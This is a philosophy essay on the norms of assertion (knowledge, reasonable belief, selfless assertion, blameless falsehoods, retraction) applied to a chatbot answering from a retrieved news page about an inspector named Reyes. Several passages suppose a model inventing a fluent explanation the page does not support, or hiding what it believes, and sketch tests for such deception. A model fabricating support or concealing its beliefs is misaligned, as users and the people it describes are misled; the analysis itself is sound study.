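Carter and Gordon accept Lackey's verdicts and suggest that Matilda needs to understand why Derek received this diagnosis. She should be able to complete the sentence "Derek was given a pancreatic cancer diagnosis because ..." informatively. Josie, similarly, should know what is polished about Mitchell's writing. Carter and Gordon distinguish the understanding Matilda needs from a general understanding of cancer. They think it would still be wrong for her to assert the diagnosis if she were a leading cancer expert but hadn't seen Derek's results, whereas a technician who could only read such results correctly might properly give it to him. Matilda also doesn't need to understand why Derek developed cancer, which a friend of his family might know.

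They apply this requirement only to some assertions. A speaker needs no such understanding to say that a bird is yellow. The requirement plausibly describes what Derek wants, but Benton's variation makes it hard to defend as a norm for the speaker. With Nancy in the room, Matilda still can't complete the sentence, yet her assertion seems proper. Derek needs access to the explanation, and he can get it from either doctor.

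The food and film cases need separate treatment. Ninan observes in *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates* that anyone who says that the crème caramel is delicious seems to have tasted it. Saying that it contains gluten does not suggest this. Simion explains the food and film cases in Gricean terms, as cases where the speaker misleads the hearer by implying first-hand experience. Carter and Gordon object to dismissing the expert cases this way, because a speaker can mislead by implying that she has better grounds than she does, which makes the fault both conversational and epistemic.

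Ordinary implications of this kind usually disappear when the speaker denies them. But "It's delicious, though I've never tried it" still sounds odd, which suggests that the requirement of first-hand experience applies to words like "delicious" and not to second-hand assertion in general. Bird and Hills leave open whether speakers need their own understanding to make aesthetic and moral claims. Users know that a chatbot has never eaten anything, so if it calls a restaurant's food delicious, they will probably take the sentence as a summary of reviews, but "Reviewers call it delicious" would be more natural.

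Lackey responded to Benton in *Assertion and Expertise* (2016). In her later *Assertoric Quality*, she again concludes that knowledge is not sufficient, and argues that whether a belief is grounded first-hand or second-hand matters as much as how well supported it is. Sarah's blood tests are hard to reconcile with that as a general rule. But Lackey's original account made the fault depend on what the hearer has a right to expect, which puts her closer to Bird and Hills than the dispute suggests. The people who consult Matilda and Smith want a judgement, and a speaker who has only someone else's judgement should not present it as their own.

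### A model with one true page

Suppose a model has retrieved one page and has nothing else on the subject. If the page is true and its writer had good reasons, the model knows the claim in the limited sense described earlier, which leaves belief aside. Its knowledge is entirely second-hand, but how isolated it is depends on the page. A snippet that mentions Reyes's dismissal in passing is like Nancy's bare diagnosis. A full article that describes the audit and quotes the bridge authority is more like the conversation Matilda and Nancy had no time for, which would have given Matilda what Lackey calls "second-hand expertise". A developer who limits how much of each page the model receives may therefore give it the claim without the reasons.

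The follow-up questions "Why?" and "How sure is that?" show how topics differ. The answers in the table may use only information from the page.

| Question and source | Can the model answer "Why?" | Can it answer "How sure is that?" |
|---|---|---|
| When does the library close on Saturday? The library's website gives 4 p.m. | No, but few users would ask | Yes, if the page is current, since the library sets its own hours |
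| Why did Reyes leave her post? The Gazette reports that she was dismissed for falsifying records. | Only if the article describes the evidence | Only to the extent that the article shows how the reporter found out |
| Can I take these two medicines together? A hospital leaflet says that patients can. | Only if the leaflet gives the reason | Not for this user, whose dose and other illnesses may matter |

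When someone asks a model when the library closes, the model does the job of a reference desk. People who ask a librarian this want the correct time, and they don't care whether the librarian read it off a screen. "It closes at 4 p.m." is a proper answer even though the knowledge behind it is as isolated as Matilda's.

A user might treat the Reyes question the same way, as a request for whatever is on record. But "She was dismissed for falsifying inspection records" can also sound like the conclusion of someone who has investigated. The user who asks about the medicines is more likely to want advice, and a pharmacist who had read only one leaflet would be in much the same position as Matilda. A librarian would hand over the leaflet and suggest asking a pharmacist. A chatbot answers all three questions in the same window and often in the same tone, so users have few clues about which role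 it is playing.

Bird and Hills also point out that the committee chose Smith, the NASA manager, for his engineering credentials, which are evidence that he reasons well about shuttles but not that he knows whom to believe. If he relies on a co-worker, the committee may still learn the truth, but it can't know that it has. Similarly, a model's high score on a medical examination is some evidence of what it can work out for itself, but much weaker evidence that it picks good leaflets.

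A model could also invent support for an isolated claim, a risk that Matilda's case doesn't show. If asked why Derek has this diagnosis, Matilda would probably admit that she hasn't seen the results. If a model is asked why it says that Reyes was dismissed, it could give a fluent explanation based on what usually happens when inspectors falsify records, describing auditors and a disciplinary hearing even though the page mentions neither. To pass the "Why?" test, the explanation has to come from what the model retrieved.

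### What would make the flat answer proper

A visible source can partly fill the role that Nancy fills when she attends the appointment. If the Gazette article sets out its evidence and the user can see that the answer is based on it, the user can look there for the explanation. But an article can't address a question its writer didn't anticipate, and a page that gives only the verdict explains no more than the model does. The source may also be harder to notice than Nancy, since the user may have to open a menu to find the link. For the medical question, a leaflet may explain why most patients can combine the two medicines, but someone still has to judge whether this user is like most patients.

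Benton wonders whether Matilda's knowledge would still be isolated if three more oncologists had independently reached the same diagnosis and told her nothing else. She would have much better support for the diagnosis but still couldn't explain it. On Simion's view, that support could be enough for her to assert it, while on Carter and Gordon's it couldn't. In the Reyes case, a second newspaper report copied from the Gazette would add almost nothing. A published disciplinary decision would confirm the dismissal and give the reasons for it, so it would do more to justify the flat answer than several further reports of the dismissal.

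The remaining possibility is a role in which hearers don't expect the speaker's own judgement and little depends on the answer. The library question has both features. A provider could remove the expectation of judgement by presenting its system plainly as a lookup service, but only if the system behaves like one. If it also advises the user about the two medicines, the user has good reason to expect the advice to rest on more than one leaflet. Presenting the system as a lookup service also doesn't lower the stakes for Reyes, who has as much to lose from a flat accusation whether the user thinks it comes from an investigator or a librarian.

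## Selfless assertion

Matilda knew Derek's diagnosis but, in Lackey's view, had no right to state it flatly. In an earlier paper, *Norms of Assertion* (2007), Lackey argued that, conversely, speakers sometimes have every right to assert something they don't believe and therefore don't know. She calls such statements selfless assertions. A model that could say from its training that Reyes retired, but instead relays the Gazette's report that she was dismissed, looks much like one of Lackey's speakers.

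### The teacher, the doctor and the juror

Stella is a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade. She has believed in creationism since she was very young and thinks evolutionary theory is false. But she recognizes that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly favours evolution and admits that her own view rests on faith. Since she thinks teachers should present what the evidence best supports, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*.

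Sebastian is a paediatrician who has researched childhood vaccines. He recognises that all the evidence shows no connection between vaccines and autism. But his daughter was diagnosed with autism shortly after a vaccination, and in his grief and exhaustion he is no longer convinced of this. He realises that the trauma probably caused his doubts. When a patient's parents ask about the rumours, he tells them that there is no connection.

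In one of Lackey's cases, Martin grew up among racists and has begun to notice how this affected him. He serves on the jury in the trial of a black man accused of raping a white woman. The prosecution's evidence is weak and the defence's is strong, but Martin can't stop feeling that the man is guilty, and he suspects that this comes from his own racism. Outside the courthouse, a childhood friend asks whether the man did it, and Martin says no. Lackey includes the case because Martin is no longer speaking as a juror, so professional duty can't explain his answer.

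All three lack the belief for reasons unrelated to the evidence, see that the evidence strongly supports the claim, and assert it because of that evidence. Lackey's argument, applied to Stella, is:

1. Stella's assertion is proper as an assertion, and not merely useful or kind.
2. Stella does not believe what she asserts.
3. Knowing something requires believing it.
4. Therefore, Stella properly asserts something she does not know.
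5. Therefore, the knowledge norm is false.

The argument also counts against the belief norm and the justified belief norm. Lackey's reasonable-belief norm permits Stella's assertion, because it would be reasonable for her to believe in evolution and she makes the assertion for that reason.

*Against selfless assertions* (Milić, 2016) discusses a reply by Martin Montminy, who rejects the first premise. Montminy thinks Stella breaks the norm of assertion but is right to do so, because her duty as a teacher matters more. He compares her to someone who shouts "That is your train" without knowing that it is, so that another passenger won't miss it. The comparison isn't very close, because the person on the platform thinks it is probably the right train but has no time to check, whereas Stella has overwhelming evidence and is in no hurry.

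A more serious worry about the first premise arises if Stella tells the class, "Modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but I don't believe it." This is a Moorean sentence, and if each half is proper, it is hard to see why the whole sounds absurd. Lackey answers that it breaks a further norm against misleading the hearer. She compares it to a remark about Nina, who usually goes to the bar only after losing a tennis match. Today Nina won and went for a drink with her opponent. Someone who knows this and says only that she went to the bar after her match misleads a friend who knows her habits. Milić replies that the remark about Nina is misleading but not absurd, so misleadingness can't be the whole explanation. He seems right, because Stella's sentence would still sound absurd to a pupil who knew about her faith and was in no danger of being misled.

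### Turri's experiments

Turri replies that the speakers do believe what they say. Turri's *Selfless Assertions* reports four online experiments in which American participants read a version of Sebastian's or Stella's story. They then rated statements about the speaker's state of mind and about whether the speaker should say what he or she said, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The percentages below are the shares of participants who agreed at least somewhat.

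| Story | Participants | State of mind they rated | Agreed that the speaker has it | Agreed that the speaker should say it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian | 99 | Believes or knows, "at least on some level" | 89% | 84% |
| Sebastian | 51 | Believes or knows | 73% | 67% |
| Stella | 150 | Believes, knows or recognizes, "at least on some level" | 81% | 87% |
| Sebastian, who "does not believe that there is no connection" | 50 | Believes, and separately knows, "at least on some level" | 80% believes, 74% knows | 76% |

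In the first three experiments, each participant rated only one of the states of mind. Turri also removed Lackey's statements that the speaker doesn't believe the claim, to learn how people naturally read the stories. He restored one of these statements for the last experiment, and most participants still attributed the belief to Sebastian. Turri concludes that selfless assertion poses no threat to the knowledge norm. Lee (2017), in *Knowledge Is (Still) the Norm of Assertion*, also argues that such cases don't fit ordinary intuitions well.

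The obvious objection is that Lackey stipulated that Sebastian lacks the belief, rather than leaving readers to work out what he believes. Tebben, in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, says that Turri's participants either never received this stipulation or rejected it, so they were not judging her case. To refute her, an experiment would need people who accept that Sebastian lacks the belief and still say that he shouldn't have spoken. Turri thinks stipulation is of limited use here because people strongly tend to assume that speakers believe what they say, as even very young children do. But this tendency doesn't show that Sebastian must have the belief.

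Gaszczyk (2019), in *A Critique of Turri's Experimental Research on Selfless Assertions*, adds that participants who said that Stella believes in evolution contradicted the story, and that Turri never asked them whether she also believes in creationism. The word "should" is also ambiguous. Participants may have meant that a teacher should teach the textbook, rather than that Stella's statement met the norm of assertion. Turri's own data give this some support, since participants who thought it morally worse to keep evolution from schoolchildren agreed more strongly that Stella should tell them about it (a correlation of magnitude 0.62).

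One of Gaszczyk's criticisms fails. He claims that Turri asked about knowledge only with the phrase "at least on some level", and predicts that without it barely half of participants would say that Sebastian knows. But Turri's second experiment asked without the phrase, and knowledge received a slightly higher average rating than belief (4.28 against 4.12). The groups were small, about 25 people each, but nothing in the results suggests that people attribute the belief but not the knowledge.

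The experiments are better evidence about hearers than about the norm of assertion. If most people attribute a belief to Sebastian even when the text says he lacks it, a notice that a chatbot "answers from documents and holds no views" may not stop users from thinking that it believes Reyes was dismissed. Turri didn't test chatbots, so this is a guess, but it is another reason not to rely on general notices.

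### Whether the speakers are asserting, hedging or lying

Turri has also suggested that Stella speaks for science educators, who do know that humans evolved. On this view she makes two assertions with one sentence, a proper one on behalf of her profession and an improper one on her own behalf. If she had begun with "Speaking just for myself here", she would have been lying. Milić agrees with that but points out that Stella didn't say those words, and that Turri hasn't shown that she asserted anything just for herself.

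Tebben gives an example that involves no institution. Bruno is depressed and believes his life will be full of frustration and sorrow, but he knows that this belief is a symptom of his depression. He considers his loving family and stable job and, trying to tell his wife the truth, says that he has a happy future ahead. Bruno speaks only for himself, so the appeal to an institution can't explain every selfless assertion.

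Milić proposes that Stella's sentence has an unspoken hedge. In the classroom, "Modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*" means that this is so according to the best available evidence, and Stella believes and knows that hedged claim. He tests for a hedge by asking what the speaker would have to defend if challenged. A teacher could defend herself by citing the evidence, and it would be out of place to press her for more. But a person who reads "six o'clock" from a stopped watch has to take the statement back, even though it was six o'clock according to the watch, so that statement has no unspoken hedge. Milić also offers a variant in which Stella's sentence has no hedge, but she performs a speech act other than assertion, called presenting, which commits her only to what her source supports.

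Gaszczyk (2019), in *Are Selfless Assertions Hedged?*, objects that Milić has no clear criterion for telling hedged assertions from flat ones. Tebben attacks the test more directly with a case outside the classroom, in which Stella tells her own children that humans evolved and they reply, "But Mom, you don't even believe that!" Citing the evidence won't answer them unless she adds that evidence, not faith, shows what is true in such matters, and then she has to defend evolution itself.

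If Milić's account applied to chatbots, "She was dismissed" would mean "According to the retrieved page, she was dismissed", and the answer would be a true report. His own test counts against this reading when the user has asked why Reyes left. A provider that learned she had retired would have to correct the answer, as the person with the stopped watch would, and could not defend it as an accurate description of the Gazette.

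Milić thinks that Martin, the juror, is either lying or not making a selfless assertion. His friend probably wants to know what Martin himself thinks, and Martin hides it. Lackey denies that Martin lies, because he intends to inform his friend correctly and not to deceive him. This disagreement depends on the definition of lying. Under the traditional four-part definition, a liar states what he believes to be false and intends the hearer to believe it. Stella does this, but Sebastian does not, since Lackey describes him as confused and withholding judgement, not as believing the claim false. If it seems absurd to call Stella a liar, the definition probably needs a further condition, such as an intention to mislead the hearer about the facts.

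### Knowledge without belief

Tebben accepts Lackey's first two premises and rejects the third. He argues that knowledge requires commitment, not belief. To be committed to a claim is to be bound to reason and act as though it is true. Commitment is a normative status, like owing money on a credit card, and a person can have it without being in any particular psychological state. When Stella sincerely tells her class that humans evolved, she becomes committed to that claim. The claim is true and she has good evidence for it, so she knows it and satisfies the knowledge norm without believing what she says.

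Tebben uses eliminative materialism, the theory that there are no psychological states such as beliefs, to argue that knowledge doesn't require belief. The theory might be true, and if it were, scientists might discover this. They would then know that nobody believes anything, which would be impossible if knowing required believing. A defender of the traditional view can reply that in a world without beliefs there would be no knowledge either, and that whatever the scientists had achieved would need another name. Tebben therefore seems to assume much of what he wants to prove.

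Tebben's view would still matter for AI. If knowledge needs only commitment, a model could know things without having a mind, provided that it can be bound by what it says. But Butlin and Viebahn's doubts about sanctions are doubts about whether a model can be bound in this way. Tebben's view also makes the endorsement condition very easy to meet, since asserting a claim is enough to commit the speaker to it. The knowledge norm then requires only that the claim be true and that the speaker have good evidence for it that isn't connected to the truth by luck.

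### When the page and the training disagree

In the conflict-with-training variant, the model could state from its training that Reyes retired. The Gazette reports that she was dismissed, and the developer has instructed the system to answer from the pages it retrieves. The model answers, "She was dismissed for falsifying inspection records." If the information from its training counts as a belief, the model has asserted something it doesn't believe, and the instruction serves the same role as Stella's curriculum.

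Whether that information counts as a belief may depend on how the developers trained the model. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective in a way that falsely imagining one is a chef is not. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text have a different standard, because a false state would not be defective if it helped to predict the text. If developers then reward truthful answers, the same states can acquire truth as a standard and become beliefs. (The paper grants for the sake of argument that the states represent the world at all.) If developers rewarded truth when the model answered from memory and agreement with the page when it answered from documents, "She retired" could express a belief, while "She was dismissed" would only be a correct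 reading of the Gazette.

Evans and colleagues call a system honest if it states only what it believes. Stella would not count as honest under that definition, though few people would call her dishonest. Honesty could instead be defined as stating what one's best evidence supports.

In one version, the Gazette article is better evidence than the model's training data. The article is recent and describes an audit in detail, while the model's information that Reyes retired comes from a forum comment, posted before she left, by someone who expected her to retire soon. In the other version, the training data is better evidence. It included the bridge authority's announcement of her retirement and several accounts of her farewell party, while the Gazette article is two sentences long and names no source.

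| Better evidence | The model's answer | States what it believes | States what its best evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page | She was dismissed | No | Yes |
| The page | She retired | Yes | No |
| The training | She was dismissed | No | No |
| The training | She retired | Yes | Yes |

When the training is the better source, the answer that the developer's instruction requires is improper under both definitions. The model then resembles Norbert, a teacher whom Rachel McKinnon invented to contrast with Stella. Norbert thinks there is no evidence for evolution and teaches it only because his job requires it, and McKinnon considers his assertion improper. When the page is the better source, "She was dismissed" looks like Stella's kind of assertion, but a model that always obeys the instruction would have given this answer in either version. It is still like Norbert, even if its developer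 had a good reason for the instruction, such as that recent pages are usually more reliable than old training data.

Stella also knows where her belief comes from, which is why she can set it aside. A model usually has no record of whether its information that Reyes retired came from a forum comment or an official announcement. It may therefore be unable to tell which version of the case it is in, even if it can distinguish a detailed article from a thin one.

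Neither definition fits every case. If honesty required stating what the evidence supports, Stella would be dishonest when she told her husband at home that she doesn't think humans evolved, and that can't be right. If it required stating what one believes, a system would have to keep repeating what it learned in training after a reliable page had corrected it. The right definition seems to depend on what the hearer asked for. Stella's husband wants to know what she thinks, and her pupils want to know where humans came from. A user who asks why Reyes left her post is like the pupils, so the evidence definition is the better standard for the model's answer. It permits the false accusation when the page is better evidence, but so would any standard that lets speakers trust good sources.

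The belief definition is more useful for detecting deception, because a system that hides what it believes may do so however good the evidence is. To apply it, a tester needs a measure of belief. Hofweber and colleagues propose to derive the strength of a model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigns to the next word. A tester could also ask the model the question in a neutral setting and treat the answer as its belief. In the Reyes case, the score depends on whether the model has the Gazette article at that point:

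- If the tester measures the belief without the article, the model's belief is that she retired, and "She was dismissed" counts as dishonest. It counts as dishonest in both versions of the case, so the test would penalise a model for accepting a good correction.
- If the tester measures the belief with the article and the instruction in place, the model will probably say again that she was dismissed, and the answer counts as honest. A model that follows its documents could hardly fail this test.

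A better test would give the model the article without the instruction to answer from it. If the model then answers that Reyes was dismissed, the article has changed its answer, much as an article might change a reader's mind. If it answers that she retired, the user received the accusation only because of the instruction.

A model that tries to disclose the conflict has the same trouble with Moorean sentences as Stella. "She was dismissed, but my training indicates that she retired" sounds confused, because the first half presents the question as settled. "The Gazette reports that she was dismissed, but my training indicates that she retired" makes sense. A person in Stella's position can keep her disagreement to herself with little harm to her pupils, who have the right answer, but the user who asks about Reyes would want to know about the conflict.

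### A speaker with no beliefs

If models have no beliefs, even their proper assertions don't express beliefs, but these wouldn't be selfless assertions in Lackey's sense. Lackey's Stella, Sebastian and Martin do have beliefs, but faith, grief or prejudice has kept each of them from one that their evidence supports. According to Milić, Sarah Wright explains why their assertions are proper by saying that they would have the right beliefs without these psychological blocks. A model without beliefs has no such block to remove, which makes it more like a reference book than like Stella.

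This seems at first to help the reasonable-belief norm, which doesn't require actual belief and so doesn't automatically forbid everything a model says. Applying it still requires asking what the imaginary clerk, who has the model's documents and trained-in information, could reasonably believe. Read this way, the norm separates good answers from bad ones. It permits "She was dismissed" when the page is better evidence than the training, and forbids it when the training is better. Its second clause forbids the accusation in both versions if the model would have repeated the page regardless.

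So Lackey's norm still constrains what a model may assert, but the argument that made the norm attractive doesn't carry over. People approve of Stella because she recognizes that the evidence is against her and puts her pupils' interest in the truth ahead of her own conviction. A model that has no convictions to set aside does nothing comparable, so intuitions about Stella give little reason to apply the norm to it. The case for applying it has to rest on the interests of the model's users, who will act on what it tells them about Reyes, and of Reyes herself.

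## Breaking the norm without blame

In the reliable-source variant, the clerk does everything anyone could reasonably ask of him and still breaks the knowledge norm, because Reyes was not dismissed. Defenders of the norm call this a blameless violation, meaning that he broke the norm but has an excuse. Their critics reply that he needs no excuse because he broke no rule.

### Primary and secondary propriety

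Williamson discusses a similar case in *Knowledge and Its Limits*. On a winter's day, someone looks out of the window and sees foam, left by a film crew, that looks exactly like snow. He doesn't know that there is snow outside, because there isn't any. But it is reasonable for him to think he knows, and so to say that there is snow. On Williamson's view, he has reasonably done something that the rule forbids, like a driver who exceeds the speed limit because her speedometer is faulty.

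Keith DeRose introduced the usual terms for this idea in his 2002 article *Assertion, Knowledge, and Context*. An assertion has primary propriety if the speaker meets the norm, and secondary propriety if the speaker reasonably thinks he does. The clerk's answer has only secondary propriety. In the weak-source and contradicted-source variants it has neither, since an anonymous blog, or an article that another page contradicts, gives him no good reason to think he knows. An assertion can also have primary propriety without secondary propriety, as when a pupil states a date she has properly learned but has reason to think she is guessing.

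According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, Jonathan Adler drew a related distinction between proper assertion, which requires knowledge, and warranted assertion, which requires only full belief. Other philosophers, including Lackey and Kvanvig, reject the division into primary and secondary propriety.

### Whether a careful speaker needs an excuse

Turri, in *Objections and Replies*, sets out the critics' argument, versions of which he finds in Lackey, in Douven, and in Christopher Hill and Joshua Schechter:

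1. A speaker who makes a reasonable false assertion does not deserve criticism for it.
2. A speaker who does not deserve criticism has probably not broken the norm of assertion.
3. So the norm of assertion probably does not require truth.
4. Knowledge requires truth.
5. So the norm of assertion is probably not knowledge.

Turri rejects the second premise. He imagines Brenda, who enters a baking contest that allows only natural sugar as a sweetener. She buys a packet labelled "natural sugar", but the factory has mistakenly filled it with an artificial sweetener. Brenda deserves no criticism for using it, but she still breaks the contest's rules. The example shows that someone can break a rule blamelessly. It doesn't show that the clerk has done so, because the contest has a written rule about sugar, whereas philosophers disagree about whether assertion has a rule about truth.

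The critics also think that "excuse" is the wrong word for what the clerk has, because excuses usually explain why somebody fell short. If a man at the counter had threatened him into saying that Reyes was dismissed, the clerk would have an excuse. But in the reliable-source variant, he did what a careful clerk should do, and he would be right to train his successor to do the same. Mikkel Gerken calls the defence the "excuse maneuver" and asks its users for an independent account of excuses. The request is fair, because without such an account almost any strict norm could survive its counterexamples. For example, someone who thought that people may assert only what is absolutely certain could say that anyone who asserts what they merely know has an excuse.

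Schechter argues in *No Need for Excuses* (2017) that separating the impropriety of an assertion from the blamelessness of the speaker doesn't help, because reasonable false assertions still seem proper. The critics must then explain why the clerk should correct himself when he learns the truth. Kvanvig answers that a speaker can take back what he said without taking back the act of saying it. The clerk would say, "I was wrong, she retired." A neighbour who had made the story up would also have to admit that he shouldn't have said it.

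Williamson replies in *Justifications, Excuses, and Sceptical Scenarios* that a norm brings further standards with it. If people must keep a rule, they should also be disposed to keep it, and they should do what someone with that disposition would do in their situation. The clerk meets both further standards, which is why he seems better than a careless speaker. But Williamson thinks this gives him only an excuse for breaking the original rule, not a justification. Similarly, a man who tries to repay a loan with a forged banknote he has no reason to suspect has behaved as an honest borrower would, but he still hasn't repaid the loan.

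This partly supplies the general account that Gerken wants. But it doesn't show that assertion is like repaying a loan, where success depends on more than the borrower's conduct. A critic can still say that the derived standards are the only ones speakers have to meet. Whoever is right, the derived standards are useful for AI systems. A system that would repeat the anonymous blog as readily as the Gazette has no disposition to assert only what it knows, even when its answer matches the clerk's. A tester could check for this by swapping one source for the other.

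### Permitted assertions and good assertions

Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions. *Prescriptive and Evaluative Norms of Assertion* (Ichikawa 2024) examines a distinction that Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion draw in *Sharing Knowledge*. A prescriptive norm, which Kelp and Simion call "regulative", determines whether an assertion is permissible, while an evaluative norm determines whether it is good. A legal move in chess, for example, can be a very bad one.

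Ichikawa does not discuss blameless falsehoods, but the distinction suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. The clerk could have been permitted to answer as he did, as the critics claim, and still have made a bad assertion, because it could not give the user knowledge of why Reyes left. The norm's defenders would then be right that something was wrong with the answer.

Kelp and Simion would divide things differently. They accept the knowledge norm as the rule for permissible assertion, and they call an assertion good if it is disposed to generate knowledge in hearers by functioning normally in normal conditions. On those definitions, the clerk's answer is forbidden but might count as good. Reputable newspapers don't normally confuse one inspector with another, and when they get the story right, an answer like his gives the user knowledge.

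They also argue that the rule about permission comes from the purpose of assertion, which they take to be spreading knowledge. Ichikawa measures how reliably assertion serves this purpose with a ratio:

> reliability = number of assertions that give hearers knowledge of what was asserted ÷ number of assertions

People rarely learn something from a speaker who doesn't know it. A rule against asserting what one doesn't know would therefore mostly prevent assertions that fail to pass on knowledge, and the ratio of successes to failures should rise. Ichikawa finds this plausible, but points out that many other rules would also raise the ratio. A rule against telling people what they already know would do so, for example, because such assertions never give them new knowledge. So the purpose of assertion gives the knowledge norm no special status.

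Ichikawa also denies that we have to choose between the knowledge and justification norms. The card game Uno requires players to match the colour or number of the top card (unless they play a wild card), and also to call "uno" when they play their second-to-last card. Similarly, assertion could require both justification and knowledge. Anyone who accepts the knowledge norm and thinks that knowledge includes justification is already committed to both requirements. The clerk would then have kept one rule and broken the other. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the clerk's defenders think he broke no rule.

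The most useful reconciliation for a provider seems to be the one that treats his answer as permissible but bad. The provider should count the false answer about Reyes as a failure when it measures how often its system informs people correctly. But penalising the model for relying on the article might only make it rely less on good newspapers.

### Experiments on justified falsehoods

Both sides claim that their view matches how people ordinarily judge assertions, and several researchers have tested this. Turri, in *The test of truth* (2013), told Americans about Maria, who keeps a detailed inventory of her watches because she owns too many to remember. A guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Some participants read that the inventory was right, and others read that it was wrong, as it rarely was. Turri recruited 66 people for the first of six studies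 and excluded five who failed a comprehension question. Across the studies, nearly everyone thought that Maria should make the assertion when it was true. Most thought that she should not when it was false, although her evidence was the same.

In *The norm of assertion* (2018), Kneer found the opposite pattern. In one story, June reads the time from a station clock, not knowing that it has stopped. In another, Bob says that Jill drives an American car, unaware that she has exchanged it for a German one. Most participants found these false assertions acceptable. In *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (2021), Kneer repeated the car story in three languages with much the same result. In *No Knowledge Required*, Reuter and Brössel reused the story about Maria but replaced her inventory with an electronic database. They varied the question and whether the story mentioned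 that she knew the database was imperfect.

The table gives the share of participants who accepted the false assertion. Turri's figure comes from his later replication, *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, in which 92.7% accepted the assertion when it was true.

| Study and story | Participants analysed | "Should" say it | "Permitted" or "appropriate" to say it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turri's replication, Maria's inventory | 210 | 18.8% | Not asked |
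| Reuter and Brössel, Maria knows the database is imperfect | 54 and 65 | 18.5% | 76.9% |
| Reuter and Brössel, no mention that it is imperfect | 56 and 49 | 62.5% | 87.8% |
| Kneer 2018, the stopped clock | 337 | 65% | 85% |
| Kneer 2018, Jill's car | 350 | 65% | 90% |
| Kneer 2021, Jill's car | 461 | US 80%, Germany 75%, Japan 83% | Not asked |

(Turri's and Kneer's totals include people who read versions in which the assertion was true.)

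Part of the conflict comes from the word "should". Kneer points out that someone may be permitted to wear jeans to a wedding even if it isn't true that they should. Reuter and Brössel draw a comparison with a psychological test in which someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room. Asked whether the owner should look in the old place, people may well answer no because the object isn't there, not because they think the owner would be breaking a rule. Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, report that most people take "should say" to be about what is in the speaker's interest. When the researchers prevented that reading, participants overwhelmingly accepted assertions that were justified but false.

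Turri has some evidence against this explanation. In another experiment, he had participants rate whether the assertion was moral, rational, polite and legal. After he controlled for these ratings, participants' judgements about the assertion's truth still predicted whether they thought the speaker should make it. The word "should" also can't explain the whole difference, because Kneer used it in 2021 and at least three-quarters of participants in each country still accepted the false assertion.

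Reuter and Brössel thought that the mention of an imperfect database had made people doubt Maria's evidence. But when Turri deleted only that sentence from his original story, the answers didn't change. Reuter and Brössel's version without the sentence had also added that the fault was "unbeknownst to Maria". Kneer's stories also emphasize what the speaker doesn't know. Such phrases may lead people to judge from the speaker's position rather than their own, which would explain much of the remaining conflict. If so, readers who know that Reyes retired would tend to say that the clerk shouldn't have said she was dismissed, but would tend to approve if they had just been reminded of what the clerk could see.

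Turri explains the approval differently. When he asked people whether Brenda broke the rules of the baking contest, about half denied it, although she obviously had. When he asked whether she *unintentionally* broke them, everyone agreed. He calls this excuse validation, the tendency to misdescribe what someone did to avoid blaming them. He found the same pattern with Robert. A dealer has cheated Robert into thinking he owns an 1804 silver dollar, and he tells his guests that he does. About half denied that Robert had made a false statement, but everyone agreed that he had done so unintentionally.

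This could account for some of the answers in the "permitted" column, but it is weaker evidence about assertion than about baking. Robert's case shows that people may hesitate to call a statement false, but not that they think a false statement breaks a rule. Kneer's participants, moreover, acknowledged the falsehood. In the clock story, only 1% of those who answered the "permitted" or "appropriate" question thought that June's claim was true, yet 85% still judged it acceptable to make. In a further experiment with 297 people, Kneer asked whether the speaker could be reproached. People's judgements of the assertion were better explained by how justified they thought her belief was than by whether they would reproach her.

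Turri also questions whether ordinary people separate justification from truth as philosophers do. In an experiment with 399 people, he asked whether Maria's evidence justified her in saying that she had the watch. When the claim was true, 98% said yes, but only 40% did when it was false. With the choices "actually does justify" and "only seems to justify", the figures fell to 83% and 10%. These choices may have prompted people to report that the evidence was misleading, but the difference was also large with the original wording. If people use "justified" in this way, they may agree that an assertion needs justification without being willing to accept a false one.

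There is much less disagreement about poor evidence. In another of Kneer's stories, a woman at an airport asks Carlos where the flight to Paris leaves from, and he answers "gate 24". 93% of participants accepted his answer when he had read it on the departures list, but only 16% did when he was following a hunch. In the 2021 study, no more than 12% in any country accepted an answer based on a hunch. Reuter and Brössel found that far more people permitted a justified falsehood (91% and 81% in two stories) than an unjustified truth (26% and 17%).

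None of these experiments involved a chatbot or a third person whose reputation was at stake. They suggest that people would object to an accusation based on the anonymous blog, but don't settle how people would judge one based on the Gazette. In another version of Turri's experiment, participants chose what Maria should say. When the inventory was wrong, they most often chose to have her say that she "probably" has the watch.

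### What the speaker owes afterwards

Suppose that the Gazette prints a correction the next day and the clerk reads it. He was honest and careful, but the user still believes something false because of him. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Honest but Wrong*, model this situation in two steps. The speaker asserts a claim at step 0 and may have different beliefs at step 1. The model borrows an act called "disconfirm" from a standard language for messages between software agents. To disconfirm a claim is to inform the hearer that it is false. At step 1, the clerk's assertion can have these statuses:

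| The clerk's situation the next day | Status of his assertion |
|---|---|
| He still believes that Reyes was dismissed | Maintained |
| He no longer believes it, thinks the user still finds it credible, and tells the user it is false | Retracted |
| He no longer believes it, thinks the user still finds it credible, and says nothing | Not retracted |
| He no longer believes it, but thinks the user wouldn't find it credible | None of these, since he has no belief to correct |

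An ordinary duty of honesty never requires the clerk to retract. In the model, a statement's honesty depends on what the speaker believed when he made it, so the clerk's original answer remains honest even after he discovers his mistake. If he says nothing more, he makes no dishonest statement. Icard and colleagues therefore add a duty of persistent honesty, which forbids a speaker to leave a hearer believing what the speaker no longer believes.

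They compare this duty with a consequentialist rule, which permits only the options with the best total outcome. In their example, a legal assistant tells a client that she has 30 days to appeal, then learns that she has only 15. Missing the deadline has a value of −3. If the assistant can still warn her in time, retracting scores 0 and silence scores −3, so the consequentialist rule requires him to retract. If the deadline has passed, both options score −3 and the rule allows either. Persistent honesty requires the retraction in both cases.

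The two approaches would rarely disagree about Reyes. Unlike a deadline, which passes once, a false belief about a person can do new harm whenever someone repeats or acts on it. Even if the user has already decided not to hire her, a correction may stop him from warning the next employer.

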